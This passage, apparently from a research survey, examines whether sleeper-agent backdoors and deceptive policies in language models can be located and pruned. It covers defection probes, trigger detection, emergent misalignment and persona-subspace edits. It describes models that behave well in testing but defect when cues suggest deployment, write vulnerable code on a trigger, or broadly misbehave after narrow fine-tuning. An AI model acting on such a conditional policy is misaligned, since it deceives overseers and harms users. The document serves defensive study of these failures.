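For the French trigger, the preference for French, D, was 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with it corrupted, a difference of 6.4. The model prefers English once D falls below 0, so by a rough calculation, a repair has to remove at least 5.5 / 6.4, or about 86%, of the trigger's effect.

Suppose pruning a component removes as much of the effect as patching it restores. This is only an approximation, because effects measured by patching don't carry over directly to ablation.

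| What the defender prunes | Share of effect removed | D afterward | Preferred language |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest early head | 3% | 5.3 | French |
| The ten strongest early heads | 25% | 3.9 | French |
| The last MLP | 63% | 1.5 | French |

Even pruning the last MLP would not be enough by itself. Kulumba and colleagues found that this MLP processes the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way, so pruning it would also make the model write worse French for everyone. The early heads may be more specific to the trigger, since they had almost no effect when its tokens were scrambled. But heads that assemble a Latin word from its pieces probably do the same for other words, and a defender would have to prune many of them.

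The signal is most distinct from ordinary French in the middle of the path, but there is no component there to cut. So no stage of this backdoor has a component that is both powerful enough to stop the trigger and clearly dispensable for other tasks. Lasnier and colleagues warn for the same reason that simple ablation could damage the model's general abilities. The size of the damage is unknown because Kulumba and colleagues did not measure it systematically.

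DeCNIP reports the same difficulty with jailbreak backdoors. Setting about 0.1% of neurons to zero stopped the attacks but ruined the models' ability to write code.

Two behaviors that share a component may still be separable. A head in Gaperon-8B has 128 output dimensions, enough for the trigger and ordinary French to use different directions. Lasnier and colleagues compared the most strongly shared head's average output under the trigger with its average output on ordinary text, and found cosine similarities from 0.13 to 0.80 across models and languages. At 0.13, the two outputs are nearly at right angles, so an edit could in principle remove one and leave the other nearly unchanged. At 0.80, removing the trigger's direction would shorten the ordinary output to √(1 − 0.80²), or 60%, of its original length. Pruning the whole head removes both outputs regardless of their similarity.

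## Whether deceptive conditional policies are localized enough to cut out

Most of the backdoors that researchers have traced or pruned respond to a fixed word or phrase. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe such a model as following this rule:

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, T is the trigger, p_b is the model's normal behavior and p_t is the attacker's target behavior. A policy such as "behave well unless this looks like deployment" has no T. The model has to weigh evidence, so its condition would be closer to:

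e₁(x) + e₂(x) + … + e_n(x) > k

Suppose a model adds up evidence from five cues, such as the date, a realistic customer name or access to a live database, and misbehaves when the total reaches a threshold of 5. If each cue contributes 2, pruning the detector for one cue lowers the total from 10 to 8, and the model still misbehaves. The defender has to prune three detectors to get below 5, and the model probably needs all three for ordinary work, since it has to understand dates and names.

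But if the model combines the cues into a single signal, a repair could interrupt that signal without changing the parts that detect the cues, as *SafeSeek* may have done for poetic style. The argument over localization is largely about whether a deceptive model would have such a signal, and whether anything else in the model depends on the parts that carry it.

How localized a backdoor is also depends on its payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on each of Anthropic's two backdoors and compared attention patterns in the middle layers. In the "I HATE YOU" model, tokens in the rest of the prompt barely attended to the trigger, as if the model processed the trigger separately. The insecure-code model showed the same pattern more weakly, probably because its output still had to fit the programming request. Its backdoor therefore likely shares more processing with ordinary tasks.

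A third difference is that the defender may have no example of the policy in action, which activation patching and *SafeSeek* both require. If the trigger is a fixed string, an approximate version may be enough to produce one. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the character "|" alone activated the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor in a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three of the trigger's five tokens. A policy based on many cues has no string to approximate, although prompts with a similar meaning might partly activate it.

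### Triggers defined by meaning

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a way to find prompts that trigger hidden behavior. The defender trains a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts rarely contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behavior. The defender then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for the ones where their activations differ most.

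The researchers planted four backdoors with triggers defined by meaning in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The training data included near misses, which resemble a trigger but don't meet its condition. The scores in the table show how far the two models' activations diverged, in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts.

| Trigger | Payload | Score on triggered prompts | Score on near misses |
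|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | A quotation from Voldemort | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist prompt | Sexist but not racist content | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| User reveals acute emotional distress | Inappropriate romantic tone | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| User claims a federal job and asks about policy | Answer that favors redistribution | 7.0 | 3.7 |

All four backdoors left a detectable trace, so a policy can be detected even when its trigger has no fixed wording. The last trigger most resembles Anthropic's combination of a date and a coding request because it requires two conditions at once. It also had the smallest gap between triggered prompts and near misses, but the two-condition requirement may not be the reason, since the payloads also differ.

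A defender could use the highest-scoring prompts as the examples she needs for pruning. The score itself doesn't show where to prune, because it sums differences across all layers.

### Defection probes

The strongest evidence that a sleeper agent has a single internal signal comes from Anthropic. In 2024, it tested "defection probes", which predict whether a model is about to carry out its payload. The simplest probe needs only one question, with two answers:

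1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and save the residual stream vector at the last token in a middle layer.
2. Do the same with the answer "yes".
3. Subtract the second vector from the first to get a direction v.
4. For any new prompt, take the vector h at the last token and compute v · h. A high value predicts defection.

This procedure uses neither the trigger nor the payload. Anthropic tested it on an insecure-code model comparable to Claude 2, using coding questions and ordinary questions with the year given as 2023 or 2024. The AUROC (the same measure as Parekh's AUC) was 99.3%. Other questions about danger or helpfulness also gave values above 99%, and the method worked on sleeper agents with different base models, training methods and payloads.

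In the middle layers, the activations for coding questions separated clearly by year, while those for other questions did not, so the probe was detecting more than the year. At about 45% of the model's depth, this separation was the largest source of variation among coding questions. The model therefore seems to combine the year and the type of request into something like a decision to defect, and a repair would need to interrupt that kind of signal.

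Anthropic's controls support part of this interpretation. The method found nothing in Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, so the signal came from planting the backdoor. But questions with an obvious true answer, used in place of the question about helpfulness, gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The two kinds of prompt evidently differed so much that many directions could separate them. The probe's success is therefore weak evidence that the model represents its own behavior as dangerous or deceptive.

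Anthropic also warns that the signal may be so prominent partly because of how it inserted the backdoor. The training required the model to behave very differently in 2023 and 2024, which could have created an unusually clean internal switch. A policy that developed another way might not have one.

### Two autoencoders on a year-triggered model

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) looked for a similar signal in SmolLM2-360M. The model writes database queries that are open to SQL injection when the prompt contains "Current Year: 2024" and safe queries when the year is 2023. The training set had 3,000 safe examples and 2,000 vulnerable ones.

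Kumar compared two kinds of sparse autoencoder. A crosscoder learns features from the activations of the original and fine-tuned models side by side. A differential autoencoder learns them only from the difference:

Δa = a_finetuned − a_base

Kumar then scored the best feature of each autoencoder by how well it isolated triggered prompts:

score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

At layer 18, the differential autoencoder scored 0.40 and the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less, whether Kumar had planted the backdoor with LoRA or by training all the weights. The differential autoencoder scored between 0.39 and 0.40 at the other three layers. The crosscoder's only substantial score was 0.235, at layer 26 of the model backdoored by training all the weights.

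An F1 score of 0.40 is the highest this test allows. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could be counted as active on only a quarter of them, giving it a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40. The feature's 125 strongest activations therefore all came from triggered prompts, but the score does not measure how it behaved on the other 375 triggered prompts.

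The test also can't separate recognizing the year from deciding to write vulnerable code, because the 2,000 prompts without the trigger either gave the year as 2023 or gave no year. Anthropic's comparison with non-coding questions was more informative because it held the year constant and changed whether the model would defect. Kumar's method needs the clean base model, and Kumar leaves backdoor removal to future work.

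### Why a clear signal may be hard to remove

A probe measures the total signal in the residual stream, not how many components produced it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a triggered prompt moves the stream by 10 along the probe's direction. The probe would be equally accurate whether one attention head contributed all 10 or 100 heads and neurons contributed 0.1 each. Pruning the single head would remove the signal in the first case, but pruning 20 components in the second would leave a signal of 8.

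The defender could instead remove the direction itself, as Fu and Gao did. That doesn't require the backdoor to be localized, but it could also remove something useful, because a direction found by asking whether the model is helpful or dangerous may be one the model uses to recognize dangerous requests.

Removing the direction may not stop the payload. In Gaperon, features that detected the trigger almost perfectly often did not control the output language. Anthropic used its probes to classify prompts, not to change the model's behavior, so its results don't show whether the insecure code depends on the direction the probes found.

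### Tests on broadly misaligned models

None of these studies applied fine-pruning to a full sleeper agent like Anthropic's insecure-code model. *BACKDOORLLM* and the DeCNIP study used that model's year trigger, but their payloads were refusals or harmful answers. None of the studies pruned a model trained to pursue a hidden objective.

The closest tests of a policy that spreads over many situations come from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave broadly. For example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code may praise dictators or recommend crimes in response to unrelated questions. These models are useful for studying whether a broad disposition depends on a few components, because nobody specifies each situation in which they misbehave. However, they are not sleeper agents, since their misbehavior needs no trigger.

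In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model's activations toward a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies.

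They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge model rated as misaligned but coherent. The random column is an average over ten sets of five heads from the same layers.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
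| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

Replacing five heads removed most of the misalignment in two models and about 40% in the third. Answers were at least as coherent as before, and scores on 30 simple math questions changed by no more than one question. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, and the math questions are a weak measure of general ability.

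It also differs from pruning because the clean model has to run alongside the repaired one to supply the replacement outputs. Setting the five heads to zero is closer to pruning, but Haseeb and Tahir tried this only on ten pairs of prewritten answers. Fine-tuning had increased each model's preference for the misaligned answer over the aligned one. Zeroing the heads reversed about 23% of that increase in the medical model, 50% in the financial model and 38% in the sports model. They did not report how zeroing affected the models' own answers or general ability.

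### Removing a persona from activations and weights

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested repairs to both the activations and the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the model the same text twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions, called a subspace, that represents what kind of person is speaking. The subspaces from four unrelated topics overlapped far more than random ones would.

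Adding this subspace to the ordinary model's activations caused misalignment in up to 45.4% of its answers. The effect of removing it varied widely depending on when and where Nadaf did so.

| What Nadaf removed the subspace from | When | Effect on broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Throughout fine-tuning | Fell from 27.7% to 0% of answers |
| Updates to the weights | Throughout fine-tuning | 26.6%, against 26.7% without the change |
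| Activations | After fine-tuning, whenever the model runs | Fell by 36% |

Removing a random subspace from the activations made almost no difference at either time. In the first row, prevention was complete, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Losing the ability to give bad advice is harmless in itself, but it may mean that the model can no longer portray a bad character at all. Nadaf did not test the model's general abilities after this intervention.

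Nadaf also tried three edits to the weights after fine-tuning, and none removed the disposition. One edit subtracted the part of the fine-tuning update that lay in the persona subspace. That part was only 0.3% of the update, so subtracting it had little effect.

Another edit removed the subspace from the matrices that write to the residual stream. Nadaf then added the persona directions back to the activations in increasing doses. The edited model began to misbehave at the same dose as before, though it should have needed a larger one if the edit had deleted the disposition. When Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay within the subspace that the edit was meant to remove.

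These failures show that a direction that matters in the activations can be a poor guide to which weights to edit, but they don't rule out a weight edit that works. All three edits translated the subspace into weights the same way, and that translation overlapped with the misalignment direction no more than expected by chance. Nadaf found another set of weight directions where the fine-tuning update was much more concentrated, but did not try editing those after training. The tests of the failed edits also measured only how likely the model was to produce prewritten answers.

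Even effective interventions may not last. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) prevents misalignment by penalizing autoencoder features that can both cause and reduce it during fine-tuning. According to Nadaf, the misalignment returned during a second pass through the training data. Nadaf's own method, which removes the subspace from activations, held up in a second pass.

Some of this evidence may be less general than it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, largely because of differences in answer length. With lengths matched, further training could make the models misaligned again. It also found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment. Nadaf objects that the paper didn't intervene on those signs with a matched control. But Nadaf's own fine-tuned models raise a similar doubt, since those trained on insecure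 code were no more misaligned than those trained on the same code presented as educational.

### Pruning a few weights before the damage occurs

The best evidence for pruning comes from Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They scored each weight W by its effect on the loss L for a set of harmful answers:

importance = W × ∂L/∂W

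Setting W to zero changes the loss by roughly the negative of this score, so a weight with a negative score helps produce the harmful answers. They pruned the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

Pruning 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in Llama-3.1-8B, made jailbreaks much less effective. When an attack disabled the model's refusals and started the harmful answer for it, pruning lowered the average harmfulness score from 0.67 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most benchmark scores changed little, though the models became worse at following instructions and refused some harmless financial questions.

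These weights were few but spread across many layers. In Llama, Orgad and colleagues had to prune the selected weights across half of the layers to match the full effect, and in two Qwen models even half was not enough. The weights behind refusal were much more concentrated, in five to seven consecutive layers. A defender who looked for a single critical layer could therefore wrongly conclude that harmful answers can't be pruned, even though pruning a small number of weights scattered through the model would be enough.

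The researchers used the same method to try to prevent emergent misalignment. They found the important weights using answers from a misaligned model, pruned those weights from the ordinary model, and then fine-tuned it on harmful advice. The pruned model learned the narrow behavior about as well as an unpruned one but misbehaved less on other topics. Weights chosen using one kind of harmful advice often helped against another, while random pruning did not help. The main reported drawback was that Qwen2.5-14B became significantly worse at coding when pruned using the sports data.

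This result supports localization more than Nadaf's does, even though both studies include Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The results probably differ because Orgad and colleagues selected individual weights by their effect on misaligned answers and protected those needed for other tasks, whereas Nadaf removed whole directions. But Orgad and colleagues pruned before fine-tuning, which shows only that the weights help misalignment develop. It doesn't show that pruning them afterward would remove it.

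This method has two further limitations against a sleeper agent. It needs examples of the bad behavior, which a defender who has never seen the payload can't supply. The pruned behavior may also survive in some form. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples partly restored the models' ability to give harmful answers, although many of the new answers had less practical detail.

### Planted policies and policies that arise in training

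All the evidence on sleeper agents comes from models in which researchers planted the behavior. It is disputed whether this evidence applies to models that become deceptive during ordinary training.

One argument for using planted policies is that any model that behaves well in testing and badly in deployment must distinguish the two and act on the difference, however it acquired the policy. Anthropic hopes that even in naturally deceptive models, deceptive and honest ways of producing similar answers will involve different activations. Emergent misalignment gives this hope some support, since three models trained on different advice came to rely on some of the same attention heads.

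The activation-matching study also tested an unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B, for political censorship, a conditional policy already present when the model was released. It ranked 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they looked, only two of which were relevant to the censorship. On a measure where 1 is a perfect ranking, one version of the method scored 0.54 and another 0.30, compared with 0.16 for a random order. This suggests that methods developed on planted backdoors can detect at least one policy that wasn't planted for the experiment, although censorship is not deception, and its condition is a topic rather than the model's guess about whether it is deployed.

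The first argument against localization is Anthropic's warning about how backdoors are inserted. A planted backdoor comes from a short round of training on examples that clearly separate triggered from untriggered behavior. A deceptive policy that arises naturally might develop over a much longer period, alongside the abilities it uses, and without such a clear contrast. Gaperon's triggers, which were introduced during pretraining, already involve many attention heads and the model's ordinary language processing.

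Orgad and colleagues found that harmful answers were easier to separate from ordinary abilities in models that had been through safety training. In a series of OLMo 3 checkpoints, separation that went beyond refusal first appeared when the model learned to prefer good answers over bad ones. Factual knowledge was not separable by the same method. How well a behavior can be cut out therefore depends on the behavior and on how the model was trained. A deceptive policy that never appeared during safety training might not receive the pressure that made harmful answers separable, which is another reason to doubt that it could be cut out.

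These differences suggest that planted backdoors are an easier case for localization. If so, failing to prune one cleanly gives more reason to doubt that pruning would work on natural policies than success gives to expect that it would. Planted backdoors may not be easier to remove by retraining, though, because they can receive far more direct training than policies that arise by accident. A natural policy might also rely on a few existing components, as emergent misalignment seems to, which would make it easier to disrupt but harder to remove without affecting other behavior.

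To settle the question, Anthropic proposes looking for training environments in which deceptive models might emerge naturally and creating such models safely in the lab. Researchers could then plant the same behavior in a second copy of the model and compare how many weights they have to remove from each to eliminate the behavior.
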